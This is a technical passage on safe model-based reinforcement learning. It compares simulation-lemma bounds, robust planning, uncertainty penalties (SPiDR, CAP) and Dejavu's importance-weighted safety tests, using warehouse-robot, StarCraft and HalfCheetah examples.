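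For each agent's internal state, the world model computes a prediction before the next observation arrives and a corrected estimate afterwards. The KL divergence between the two was 3.2 to 6.5 nats per agent in the logged runs. Pinsker's inequality then gives upper bounds of 1.27 to 1.80 on the total variation distance, which can never exceed 1. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality gives upper bounds of at least 0.98.

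In the same runs, the total variation between the prediction and the corrected estimate, estimated directly, was 0.66 to 0.77 per agent. These values are upper estimates of the model's true error because the corrected estimate uses an observation that was not available when the prediction was made. If the next state is one of 25 equally likely outcomes and the observation reveals which, even a perfect model has a divergence of 3.2 nats and a total variation of 0.96. Whether the model is accurate enough for a useful bound therefore cannot be determined from the logs.

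### Imagined cost and real cost

Because the bound wasn't useful, Shmueli and Shperberg compared imagined and real cost directly in 18 runs. Three runs used a StarCraft battle between two teams of eight units, where each lost unit adds 1 to the cost. The other 15 used HalfCheetah. The model underestimated the cost in 17 of the 18 runs, and in the other run the real cost was nearly zero.

On StarCraft, the real cost of a 14-step window was 1.08 ± 0.13 (mean and standard deviation over three runs), while the imagined cost was 0.73 ± 0.02, a third lower. On HalfCheetah, with a budget of 25 and the paper's usual training method, the real cost was 0.056 ± 0.015 and the imagined cost was 0.037 ± 0.017. The imagined cost was 35% lower on average, but the shortfall varied widely across the three runs, at 68%, 23% and 4%. In the other 12 runs, which used different ways of weighting cost, the average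 shortfall ranged from 67% to 220% of the real cost. The shortfall can exceed 100% because the model can predict negative costs.

The bound has to allow for the largest possible gap, but the StarCraft gap of 0.35 is only about 0.3% of that maximum, and the HalfCheetah gap of 0.020 is about 0.15%. The real costs are also small, though, so each gap is still a third of the real cost. On HalfCheetah, the gap adds up to about 1.5 per episode, which matters little with a budget of 25 but a good deal with a budget of 5.

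The single-step cost predictions explain little of the shortfall. On StarCraft their average error was under 1% of the real cost, while the estimate of $B_V$ was positive in all three runs, which suggests that the shortfall comes mainly from errors in the predicted transitions. However, the estimates do not reproduce the measured gaps when inserted into the identity. The StarCraft estimates give a gap of about 0.83, more than twice the measured one, and the HalfCheetah estimates give 0.002, a tenth of the measured gap there. One reason may be that the estimate of $B_V$ uses a learned cost-to-go that also covers steps beyond the 14-step window.

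The measured gap is only a proxy. The comparison spreads each episode's total logged cost evenly over its steps, so it misses windows in which many units die at once. The imagined runs start from stored states, some of which older policies visited, while the real costs come from recent episodes, so part of the gap may come from the starting states. The paper also did not measure how often the model predicts the steps on which a unit dies.

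### Setting the price of cost

The shortfall matters for training because CA-MAMBA, like the planner of Vaswani and colleagues, raises a Lagrange multiplier (the weight on cost) when cost is above its limit and lowers it when cost is below. If the multiplier is updated from imagined cost, it can stop rising once imagined cost meets the limit, even though the real cost is still above it. A multiplier updated from measured cost can settle only where the real constraint holds.

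Shmueli and Shperberg compared the two rules with the weight on cost fixed at 1, equal to the weight on reward, and with it set to 0. The table shows the cost at the end of training and, where reported, the number of runs that ended within the limit.

| Price of cost | StarCraft, limit 0 | HalfCheetah, limit 5 | HalfCheetah, limit 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.28 ± 0.95 | 474 ± 318 (0 of 3) | 400 ± 381 (0 of 3) |
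| Follows imagined cost | 2.49 ± 0.43 | 29.1 ± 48.0 (2 of 3) | 87.0 ± 75.0 (1 of 3) |
| Follows measured cost | 2.05 ± 0.42 | 18.2 ± 15.9 (1 of 3) | 16.6 ± 2.0 |
| 1, first set of runs | 1.75 ± 0.20 | 0.6 ± 0.3 (3 of 3) | 2.7 ± 1.4 (3 of 3) |
| 1, second set of runs | – | 2.4 ± 2.1 (3 of 3) | 1.2 ± 2.1 (3 of 3) |

The evidence for measured cost is weaker than the argument for it. On StarCraft the difference is about one standard deviation. With a limit of 5 on HalfCheetah, measured cost gave the lower average, but fewer of its runs met the limit. The difference is clearest at a limit of 25, but the two sets of runs there date from different months. Three newer runs with measured cost ended at 10.2 ± 4.4, which supports the same conclusion.

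On StarCraft, the penalty weight reached 0.54 when it was updated using measured cost, but only 0.22 when it was updated using imagined cost. The model underpredicting cost could explain this gap, but so could a difference in scale, because the imagined cost is a discounted sum starting from stored states, while the measured cost covers a whole episode.

The results with a fixed cost weight of 1 show that the model's cost predictions were useful even though the bound was vacuous. On StarCraft, this weight reduced the cost from 5.28 to 1.75 and raised the share of battles won from 63% to 97%. Training rescales the estimated effects of actions on cost to a standard size, so a model that understates every cost by a third still pushes the policy in the right direction. But the weight has to suit the task. With a weight of 5, the StarCraft agents learned to avoid combat and won no battles.

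No penalty weight can correct for a model that misses a hazard altogether. In the paper's example, a safe action has no reward and no cost, and an unsafe one has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. If the model predicts a cost of 0 for both, the agent always chooses the unsafe action. The measured violations keep raising the penalty weight indefinitely without changing that choice.

### Short rollouts

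A common remedy for accumulating model error is to simulate only a few steps at a time. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, start many short simulated runs, called rollouts, from states recorded in the real environment. Let $\epsilon_D$ be the model's average error on the data at the worst time step, and $\tau$ the largest difference between the new policy and the data-collecting one. In terms of costs, their bound on the gap for rollouts of $k$ steps is

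$$2c_{\max}\left[\frac{\gamma^{k+1}\tau}{(1-\gamma)^2}+\frac{(\gamma^k+2)\,\tau}{1-\gamma}+\frac{k\,(\epsilon_D+2\tau)}{1-\gamma}\right].$$

For rollouts of $k$ steps, the model error in the bound has a factor of $k/(1-\gamma)$, compared with $\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$ for full-length rollouts. With a discount of 0.99 and an average error of 0.01, 10-step rollouts reduce this part of the bound from 198 to 20. Luo and colleagues say that such methods keep rollouts below about 10 steps because of the squared horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)^2$.

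Taken literally, however, the bound implies that the best length is 0, which means not using the model at all, even if it is perfect. Each additional step reduces the first two terms in the brackets by at most $\tau/(1-\gamma)$ in total and increases the third by at least $2\tau/(1-\gamma)$.

Janner and colleagues attribute this to the pessimistic assumption that the model's error grows by $2\tau$ when the policy changes by $\tau$. They measured the growth and found it was slower for models trained on more data. If the model's error $\epsilon'$ under the new policy is known, it replaces $\epsilon_D+2\tau$, and the 2 in the second term disappears. Adding a rollout step then lowers the bound as long as $\epsilon'<\gamma^k\tau$. With $\tau=0.01$ and $\epsilon'=0.005$, the best rollout length is 69 steps. The bound at that length is still 169, above the largest possible cost of 100, so although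 the analysis can justify using short rollouts, it does not certify the resulting policy.

These bounds also have no term for the value estimate that completes each rollout. Costs continue after the last simulated step, and a separately trained network, the critic, estimates the rest. Shmueli and Shperberg add the missing term to their identity. For a rollout of $n$ steps it is

$$\gamma^n\,\mathbb{E}\big[G_n-V(x_n)\big],$$

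where $G_n$ is the real discounted cost from step $n$ onwards and $V(x_n)$ is the critic's estimate of it. With a discount of 0.99 and 14 steps, $\gamma^n$ is 0.87. The simulated steps then carry only 13% of the discounted weight, and the critic supplies the other 87%. For the warehouse robot, a critic that underestimates the remaining cost by 2 would lower the predicted cost by 1.74, even if the model were perfect. The robot's budget leaves room for a gap of only 1.

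*The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) shows that the critic can fail badly even without model error. Sims, Lu and colleagues replaced the learned model with the true dynamics in methods that learn from a fixed data set with short rollouts, and the methods failed completely in most environments.

The critic overestimates returns because rollouts can reach some states only at their last step. Its estimates for these states help determine its estimates for earlier ones, but training never corrects them because no rollout continues from there. The optimizer then steers the policy toward the states with the most overestimated returns. In one analysis, rewards on the order of $10^8$ would have been needed to explain the critic's values, while the rewards in the rollouts stayed below 10.

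Sims and colleagues studied returns, not costs. With a cost constraint, the corresponding error would be to underestimate the cost just beyond the end of the rollout. Restricting the critic to nonnegative values would keep this error from growing without limit, but the critic could still miss a hazard by estimating its cost as 0.

A later method, from *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024), estimates where the model is reliable and adjusts the length of its rollouts accordingly. This limits the error from simulated transitions, but where a rollout ends early, more of the predicted cost depends on the critic. If the model is unreliable there because data are scarce, the critic may be unreliable for the same reason.

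### Vacuous bounds and unsafe policies

A policy with a vacuous bound may be safe or unsafe, and the gap between its predicted and true cost may be small or large. The robot with two equivalent aisles has a tight bound of 90.8 and a gap of 0. If the earlier robot, whose model omits the risk of slipping into the busy aisle, had a 0.1 chance of slipping at each step, its tight bound would also be 90.8, but its predicted cost would be 0 and its true cost 90.8.

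In the HalfCheetah experiments, the estimated transition errors were too large for a useful bound, whether the weight on cost stayed at 1 or started at 1 and was then adjusted based on measured cost. All 12 runs with the fixed weight ended within their limits, but two of the six with the adjusted weight did not.

The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) cites reports that constrained model-based policies can still violate their constraints during learning and exploration. It concludes that satisfying a cost limit inside a model does not prove that the model predicted the real cost correctly, or that the cost covers every relevant harm. If the warehouse robot's cost counts only time near workers, the cost gap can be 0 even when the robot knocks over shelves.

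## Robust planning, cost penalties and tests on real data

When the margin needed to cover a model's worst-case error is larger than the whole cost budget, a designer can still compute the policy's highest cost over a set of plausible models, add a cost penalty to each step where the model is uncertain, or test the finished policy on data from the real system.

| Approach | What remains of the simulation lemma | What the designer must assume | Real data |
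|---|---|---|---|
| Robust planning | A direct calculation of the worst case replaces the bound | The true dynamics lie in the chosen set | To choose the set |
| Cost penalty | The exact identity, with an upper bound on the error at each state-action pair | The penalty covers the error wherever the simulated policy goes | To tune the penalty |
| Test on real data | An estimate of how much data the test needs | A safe policy already runs and sometimes takes the new policy's actions | Often thousands of runs |

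### The worst case over a set of models

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) defines an uncertainty set as all plausible transition probabilities, for instance those that fit the recorded data. Robust planning evaluates a policy by its highest expected cost over this set.

The calculation is manageable if the set is *rectangular*, which means that the probabilities at one state-action pair can take any permitted value whatever the values elsewhere. As *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026) explains, the search for the worst case then splits into a separate small problem for each pair. If $\mathcal U(s,a)$ is the set of permitted next-state distributions, the worst-case cost-to-go satisfies

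$$V(s)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\Big[c(s,a)+\gamma\max_{p\in\mathcal U(s,a)}\sum_{s'}p(s')V(s')\Big].$$

This is the ordinary Bellman equation with an added maximum. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty* (2021) notes that dynamic programming solves such equations when the set is known. The method starts from any guess for $V$ and applies the right-hand side repeatedly until the values stop changing.

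To illustrate one step of the recursion, consider the earlier table of three next states, in which the model gives probabilities of 0.91 for an empty aisle, 0.08 for a worker at a distance and 0.01 for a worker within reach. Suppose that no other next state is possible and that the costs-to-go are 3, 6 and 15, so the expected cost-to-go is 3.36. If the set permits a total variation error of 0.01, the worst distribution moves 0.01 of probability from the state with the lowest cost-to-go to the one with the highest, which raises the expectation by 0.12 to 3.48. The standard bound allows an increase of 1, which is 0.01 times an assumed difference of 100 between costs-to-go.

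The recursion can also use a different error limit at each pair. In the three-state warehouse example, the model gives the busy aisle a probability of 0.04 instead of 0.05, so the predicted cost is 3.96, while the true cost is 4.95.

| Where the set permits an error of 0.01 | Worst-case cost | Predicted cost plus tight bound |
|---|---|---|
| Only at the junction | 4.95 | 53.7 |
| At every state-action pair | 51.7 | 53.7 |

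In the first row, robust planning certifies the policy for a budget of 5. In the second row, the worst case includes a small chance at every step of slipping from the clear aisle into the busy one, and the result is hardly better than the bound. The gain therefore comes mainly from knowing where the model is accurate. The worst-case cost cannot exceed the predicted cost plus the tight bound, because the tight bound covers every environment in the set.

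### The price of robustness

The guarantee holds only if the true dynamics lie in the set, and it takes a lot of data to ensure this with a small set. With the 500 samples used for the table of three next states, the set needs a radius of about 0.07 in total variation to contain the true probabilities for that single pair with 95% confidence, which is seven times the radius in the example.

The shape of the uncertainty set also matters. A set built by varying only the friction and mass in a simulator leaves out every other kind of error, such as a missing wall. A set that limits the KL divergence of the true distribution from the model excludes any transition to which the model gives probability 0. A total variation set includes such transitions, but it also includes many that are physically impossible. Rectangularity makes the plan more cautious still, because the worst case may combine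 a slippery floor in one aisle with a dry floor in the next, even if all the floors are the same.

In a constrained problem, the environment with the worst return may not be the one with the worst cost. A slippery floor lengthens the robot's braking distance and raises its cost, while a rough floor slows it down and lowers its return. A robust constrained planner plans for both, even though the floor can't be slippery and rough at once.

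This also rules out the usual method of subtracting a weighted cost from the reward and solving an ordinary decision problem, because the weighted sum is no longer the value of a policy in any single environment. Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2024) prove in *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* that gradient methods can then get stuck even when the set contains only two environments. At a discount factor of 0.99, the weighted sum where these methods stop can be at least 18.6 worse than the best value.

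Kitamura and colleagues proposed an algorithm that follows the gradient of either the objective or the constraint, never their sum, and claimed that it always finds a nearly optimal policy. An erratum withdraws the claim, reporting an error in the proof and a later result that finding a nearly optimal policy is NP-hard even with rectangular uncertainty sets. An efficient algorithm for the general problem is therefore unlikely to exist. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) allows general uncertainty sets but assumes the worst-case values are available.

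Finding the best policy is hard, but checking the worst-case cost of a given policy over a rectangular set is easy. A designer can therefore train a policy by any method and use the recursion only to certify it.

### Charging for uncertain steps

A cost penalty keeps the ordinary planner and changes the costs instead. It starts from the mirror-image identity, which weights the model's errors by the policy's visits *in the model*. Suppose $u(s,a)$ is at least as large as the amount by which the model's error at a pair understates the future cost. Then

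$$J_C(\pi)\le\sum_{s,a}\hat\mu^\pi(s,a)\big[c(s,a)+u(s,a)\big].$$

The right-hand side is the policy's expected cost in the model with $c+u$ in place of $c$. Any policy that keeps this penalized cost within the budget also satisfies the real constraint.

A fixed safety margin adds the same amount to every policy's predicted cost, while a penalty adds only to the predicted cost of policies that visit places where the model is uncertain. In the earlier shortcut example, a correct penalty at the shortcut would raise the optimized policy's predicted cost from 4 to its true cost of 23.8, without changing the predicted cost of policies that avoid the shortcut.

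### SPiDR's bound and its penalty

*SPiDR* applies this idea to domain randomization, the common practice of training a policy in many simulators that differ in parameters such as mass or motor strength. Let $\xi$ stand for one setting of the parameters, $W_\xi(s,a)$ for the Wasserstein distance between that simulator's prediction and the true next-state distribution, and $L_V$ for the Lipschitz constant of the true cost-to-go. The paper's bound is

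$$J_C(\pi)\le\mathbb E_\xi\Big[\hat J_{C,\xi}(\pi)+\gamma L_V\sum_{s,a}\hat\mu_\xi^\pi(s,a)\,W_\xi(s,a)\Big].$$

Plain domain randomization keeps only the first term, the average simulated cost. A three-state example in *SPiDR* proves that this can fail however close the simulators are to reality. One action leads to a costly but rewarding state with probability 0.51 in every simulator and 0.52 in reality. If the budget allows exactly 0.51, the optimizer always chooses that action and violates the real constraint. Randomization can't help because all the simulators underestimate the probability by the same amount.

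To cover the second term, SPiDR adds a penalty to the cost of each step. Since the error of an individual simulator is unknown, it uses the largest error of any simulator:

$$\tilde c(s,a)=c(s,a)+\gamma L_V\max_\xi W_\xi(s,a).$$

The formula printed in *SPiDR* multiplies the penalty by another $1/(1-\gamma)$, which the bound does not require. The larger penalty is still safe, but at a discount of 0.99 it is 100 times larger than necessary. In the earlier Wasserstein example, where the bound on the cost gap was 0.99, the printed formula would make the penalties add up to 99, so no policy could meet a budget of 5.

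The safety theorem states that any policy whose average penalized cost is within the budget also meets the budget in the real environment. It assumes that the cost-to-go has a finite Lipschitz constant, that the error is finite everywhere, and that some policy satisfies the penalized constraint.

### Disagreement in place of error

The penalty contains two quantities that nobody can compute without real data, $L_V$ and the distance to the true dynamics. SPiDR replaces both with a multiple of the simulators' disagreement. At each step it draws one next state from each of $n$ simulators, computes the variance of every component of the state, and adds the variances up to obtain $\upsilon(s,a)$. The cost used in training is

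$$c(s,a)+\lambda\,\upsilon(s,a),$$

where the designer chooses the coefficient $\lambda$.

After this replacement, the theorem covers only a conditional statement: the policy is safe *if* $\lambda\upsilon$ is at least as large as the original penalty. An appendix to *SPiDR* gives conditions under which a suitable $\lambda$ exists. If the real dynamics and every simulator are within a KL divergence of $\epsilon$ from the average simulator, and the simulated next states always have some minimum spread, then with high probability

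$$\max_\xi W_\xi(s,a)\le C_1\upsilon(s,a)+C_2\epsilon+\sqrt{C_3/n}+C_4/n.$$

The condition on the KL divergence rules out real transitions that no simulator can produce. For example, if every simulator omits the same wall, they all predict that the robot passes through it, and the real divergence is infinite. Disagreement can also be high where the model is right, because $\upsilon$ includes each simulator's own randomness, so a noisy transition that every simulator models perfectly still receives a penalty.

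The constants are also large. For a system with 1,000 states, eight simulators and 95% confidence, the term $\sqrt{C_3/n}$ alone is about 32 times the greatest distance between any two states, which no Wasserstein distance can exceed. It would take about 37,000 simulators to bring this term below that distance. The appendix therefore explains why disagreement is a sensible signal but does not give a usable value of $\lambda$.

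In practice, the designer sets $\lambda$ by trial rather than from the theorem. *SPiDR* recommends starting with a penalty about as large as the largest cost of a single step, running the policy on the real system, and lowering $\lambda$ until the measured cost is close to the budget. If the starting value is large enough, the first deployment is safe and the later ones only improve performance.

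### SPiDR in simulation and on robots

The simulated experiments in *SPiDR* cover six tasks with five random seeds each, and test every policy in an environment whose dynamics differ from those of the training simulators. SPiDR met the constraint on all six tasks, while training in a single simulator and plain domain randomization both failed on all six. In a racing task, training used a simplified car model without tyre forces and testing used a more realistic one. Only SPiDR met the constraint there. Widening the range of the throttle parameter from 0.2 to 0.8 did not bring plain randomization within the constraint.

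The same paper checks the replacement by comparing the average of $\lambda\upsilon$ with the measured difference between real and simulated cost. The average penalty was larger than this difference on all six tasks, though only barely for a walking humanoid. In tests on three tasks with ensembles of 1 to 128 simulators, eight or more simulators were enough to keep the cost within the budget.

*SPiDR* reports five hardware trials with a remote-controlled race car and ten per policy with a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. The car's cost depends on the energy of its collisions and on whether it leaves the arena. The Go1 incurs a cost of 1 whenever a joint enters the outer quarter of its range. SPiDR's average cost stayed within the budget on both machines, while plain domain randomization met the budget in simulation but clearly exceeded it on hardware.

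RAMU, a robust method that trains in one simulator and uses a pessimistic value estimate, followed its commands in 12 ± 4.8% of the trials on the Go1 and fell in the rest. SPiDR's policies never fell. The comparison is biased towards SPiDR because RAMU trained without domain randomization, which *SPiDR* gives as the likely reason for the falls. There were also few trials. For a single policy, ten runs without a fall give a 95% upper confidence bound of 26% on the fall rate.

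A test on the car compared the penalty with a fixed margin. Lowering the simulated budget to 7.5 or to 0 reduced the real cost but did not bring it within the limit. With a budget of 0, the training algorithm found no policy that met the constraint even in simulation, so the result at that budget reflects the difficulty of the optimization as well as the size of the margin.

### A penalty that follows the measured cost

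Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use a similar penalty for a model learned from real data. Their method, CAP, alternates between planning in the model, running the policy in the real environment and refitting the model. With $n(s,a)$ recorded visits, $S$ states, $A$ actions and a permitted failure probability $\delta$, they limit the model's error at each pair by

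$$u(s,a)=\sqrt{\frac{S}{8\,n(s,a)}\ln\frac{4SA}{\delta}}$$

and multiply this by $\gamma\beta$, where $\beta$ is the size of the largest possible cost-to-go. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy that meets the budget with the penalty also meets it in reality. Replacing $\delta$ by $\delta/K$ extends the guarantee to all the policies that the agent runs in $K$ episodes of training.

SPiDR relies on an assumption about how the simulators relate to reality, whereas this theorem derives its penalty from the number of visits. But for 1,000 states, four actions, 95% confidence and $\beta=100$, the robot with a predicted cost of 4 and a budget of 5 would need about 155 billion visits to every state-action pair on its route before it met the penalized constraint. At the start of training, the penalty exceeds the budget everywhere, so no policy meets the constraint and the theorem can't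 certify any.

Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the theoretical penalty may leave no solution. They replace it with $\kappa/\sqrt{n(s,a)}$, or with a measure of the learned model's uncertainty in large problems, and adjust $\kappa$ after each episode:

$$\kappa\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \kappa+\alpha\,(J_C-d)\big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is a step size and $J_C$ is the measured cost, which in large problems comes from a single episode. The rule resembles a multiplier set from measured cost, but it raises the penalty on uncertainty and leaves the weight on predicted cost unchanged, so it hardly affects a policy that stays where the model has plenty of data.

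The adjustment removes the guarantee of safety during training, because $\kappa$ rises only after the real cost has exceeded the budget. It also cannot correct for a hazard where the estimated uncertainty is 0. Ma and colleagues report no violations during training in small grid worlds. On control tasks with high-dimensional states or images, CAP needed fewer real samples and had fewer unsafe episodes than model-free methods.

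In SPiDR, the designer starts with a cautious coefficient and lowers it by hand, while CAP uses a rule that raises or lowers it as the agent learns. SPiDR is therefore the safer choice if even one bad deployment is unacceptable, as long as the starting value is large enough.

### Testing a new policy on the old policy's data

If the designer has to measure real costs anyway, the measurements can provide the guarantee. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* presents one such method, Dejavu. A safe baseline policy already runs in the real environment. The designer trains a candidate policy in simulation and estimates its real cost from the baseline's recorded runs, before the candidate acts in the real environment.

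The estimate relies on importance weighting, which counts a recorded run more heavily if the candidate would have been more likely to produce it. Let $\pi$ be the baseline and $\tilde\pi$ the candidate. The weight after step $t$ is

$$\rho_{0:t}=\prod_{i=0}^{t}\frac{\tilde\pi(a_i\mid s_i)}{\pi(a_i\mid s_i)},\qquad J_C(\tilde\pi)=\mathbb E_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\rho_{0:t}\,c_t\Big].$$

The probability of a run is a product of action probabilities and transition probabilities. The real transition probabilities are the same under both policies, so they cancel in the ratio. The designer doesn't need to know them, and the simulator's error has no effect on the estimate.

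In the shortcut example, the old policy takes the shortcut in one run in ten, and the optimized policy always takes it. Runs with the shortcut therefore get a weight of 10 and the others get a weight of 0, so the weighted average approaches the optimized policy's true cost.

### Clipping the weights

The confidence bound requires a limit on the size of each observation, so Dejavu caps the weight at $\rho_{\max}$. The proof assumes that no weight ever reaches the cap. If one does, the estimated cost is too low, so a policy that violates the constraint may appear to satisfy it.

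The experiments in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* use a cap of about 2.7. In the shortcut example, this cap would lower the estimate from 23.8 to 6.5, which still exceeds the budget of 5. If the old policy took the shortcut in only one run in 20, the estimate would be 3.2, so a policy with a true cost of 23.8 could pass.

The designer can detect this problem by averaging the capped weights. This average is called the retained mass. It would be exactly 1 without the cap, so the amount by which it falls below 1 is how much the cap has removed. In the example with one run in 20, the retained mass is 0.14.

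Capping the ratio at each step separately would be worse. With a cap of 1 per step, the estimate cannot include any cost the candidate adds to the baseline's. If the discount is 0.99, a cap above about 1.01 per step would let the estimate's possible values grow exponentially with the length of the run.

### A bound that holds at any stopping time

An ordinary confidence bound is valid for a sample size fixed in advance. If a designer checks it after every batch and stops at the first success, the probability of a false success can exceed the level the bound was set for. Dejavu uses a bound that holds at all sample sizes simultaneously.

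The construction resembles a series of bets. Let $Y_n$ be the weighted cost of run $n$ divided by its largest possible value, and let $m$ be the cost limit on the same scale. A gambler starts with a capital of 1 and repeatedly bets that the next run will come in below the limit:

$$K_n=K_{n-1}\big(1+\lambda_n(m-Y_n)\big).$$

The stake $\lambda_n$ is chosen before the run and is small enough that the capital never becomes negative. If the true average is at or above the limit, the bets are at best fair. Ville's inequality then implies that the capital ever reaches $1/\alpha$ with probability at most $\alpha$. The designer deploys the candidate as soon as the capital reaches $1/\alpha$ and can check after every batch. (The calculation reserves a small part of the limit for costs that could arise after the recorded steps.)

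Dejavu trains the candidate only in simulation, starting from the baseline, because the candidate must not depend on the data used to test it. Keeping the test data out of training rules out the winner's curse in the test.

Once a candidate is deployed, it becomes the new baseline and the designer collects fresh data. If a candidate is refused, the designer can reuse the old data for the next one. Each test gets a share of the total permitted failure probability, and the shares never add up to more than that total, however many tests are run. When a candidate passes, later tests can use its share.

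In the experiments, the total error probability is 0.1, of which 0.025 covers the possibility that the initial policy was never safe. The first test uses about 0.019 of the total, so its capital has to reach 53. The guarantee is that, with probability at least 0.9, no policy ever deployed has an *expected* cost above the limit.

### Where the lemma and the horizon return

The simulation lemma enters only through the amount of data. Let the slack $s$ be the distance between the limit and the candidate's weighted average cost. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* proves that a test at level $\alpha$ needs on average at least

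$$2\ln\frac1\alpha\cdot\frac{\Gamma}{s}$$

runs, where $\Gamma$ is the difference between the largest possible weighted cost and the limit. A second term takes over when the weighted costs vary strongly. One of the benchmarks has the same limit, discount and largest cost per step as the warehouse robot. For a candidate with a true cost of 4 there, $s$ is about 1, $\Gamma$ is about 267, and the first test needs at least 2,100 runs on average. At 1,000 steps each, this is about two million steps in total, compared with the 600 million samples *per state-action pair* that a model-based bound required for a gap of 1.

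By the lemma, the slack is at least the difference between the real and simulated cost limits, minus the bound on the cost gap and the reserve for later costs. For the warehouse robot, with a simulated limit of 4 and a gap bound of 99, the guaranteed slack is −98. Such a low value doesn't indicate whether the test will succeed, but it doesn't weaken the safety guarantee. An inaccurate simulator wastes data because it produces candidates that fail the test.

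The long horizon reappears in the weights, which are products with one factor per step. If the candidate differs from the baseline by a small KL divergence $D$ at each step, the logarithm of the weight has a variance of about $2D$ per step. Treating it as normally distributed gives an average squared weight of $e^{2Dt}$ after $t$ steps:

| KL divergence per step | Average squared weight after 100 steps | After 1,000 steps |
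|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1.02 | 1.2 |
| 0.001 | 1.2 | 7.4 |
| 0.01 | 7.4 | about 500 million |

When the squared weights are large, a few recorded runs dominate the estimate and the test needs far more data. If the horizon is ten times as long, the divergence can be only a tenth as large. Dejavu therefore penalizes candidates for differing from the baseline and improves the policy in small steps.

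Using the simulator's cost predictions could reduce the variance, but it would triple the range of possible values. Every test would then need more data to allow for the wider range, even when the predictions were poor.

### Dejavu against three other methods

*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* compares the methods with 20 random seeds on each of its three benchmarks, using a second simulator in place of the real environment.

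| | HalfCheetah | PointGoal | IcyLake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of 1 for each step | Above 3.21 m/s | In a hazard or by a wall | On an icy tile |
| Limit on discounted cost | 5 | 8 | 1.4 |
| Main difference in the "real" environment | Motors 10–30% stronger | Motors 10–30% stronger, actions delayed by one step | Moves succeed in 30–40% of cases instead of 50% |
| Average real steps used by Dejavu | 9.57 million | 8.65 million | 0.80 million |
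| Average retained mass | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

CPO (constrained policy optimization) learns directly in the real environment and limits only how far each update may exceed the constraint. It earned the highest reward but often deployed policies above the cost limit. HCPI (high-confidence policy improvement) also tests each candidate on the baseline's data, but every test uses a fixed sample of 256 episodes and allows a failure probability of 0.075, so the total risk grows with the number of tests. It stayed safe but hardly improved the policy. SPiDR also stayed safe but earned less reward than Dejavu. Dejavu stayed within its permitted failure probability on all three benchmarks.

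The comparison does not isolate the value of the test, because the methods also differed in their training data. HCPI trained its candidates on 64 real episodes per round, whereas Dejavu used about four million simulated steps. SPiDR used real data only to tune its coefficient on three seeds of each real environment, and the step counts leave out this data. The tuning mattered, since the best value on HalfCheetah was 0.1, a seventieth of the recommended starting value.

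The retained mass shows that the cap removed weight in all three experiments, so the proof's assumption failed in each. On HalfCheetah, the retained mass averaged 0.80. If the removed weight was unrelated to cost, the estimates were about a fifth too low, and a policy with a true cost of 6.25 could pass a limit of 5. In the worst case, with a retained mass of 0.80 at every step, the error could reach 20. The evidence for safety in these experiments therefore comes from separately measuring each deployed policy's cost over at least 256 episodes, not from the theorem. Twenty seeds give only a rough check of a failure probability of 0.1, because a method that failed with probability 0.2 would still have at most two failures in 20 seeds about a fifth of the time.

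Dejavu also needs a baseline that chooses its actions at random and gives some probability to everything the candidate might do, including actions near workers. A deterministic controller always takes the same action in a given state, so it provides no evidence about any other action there. The guarantee also assumes that runs are independent and that the real dynamics never change. If the warehouse hires more workers after the test, the recorded costs no longer describe the robot's environment.
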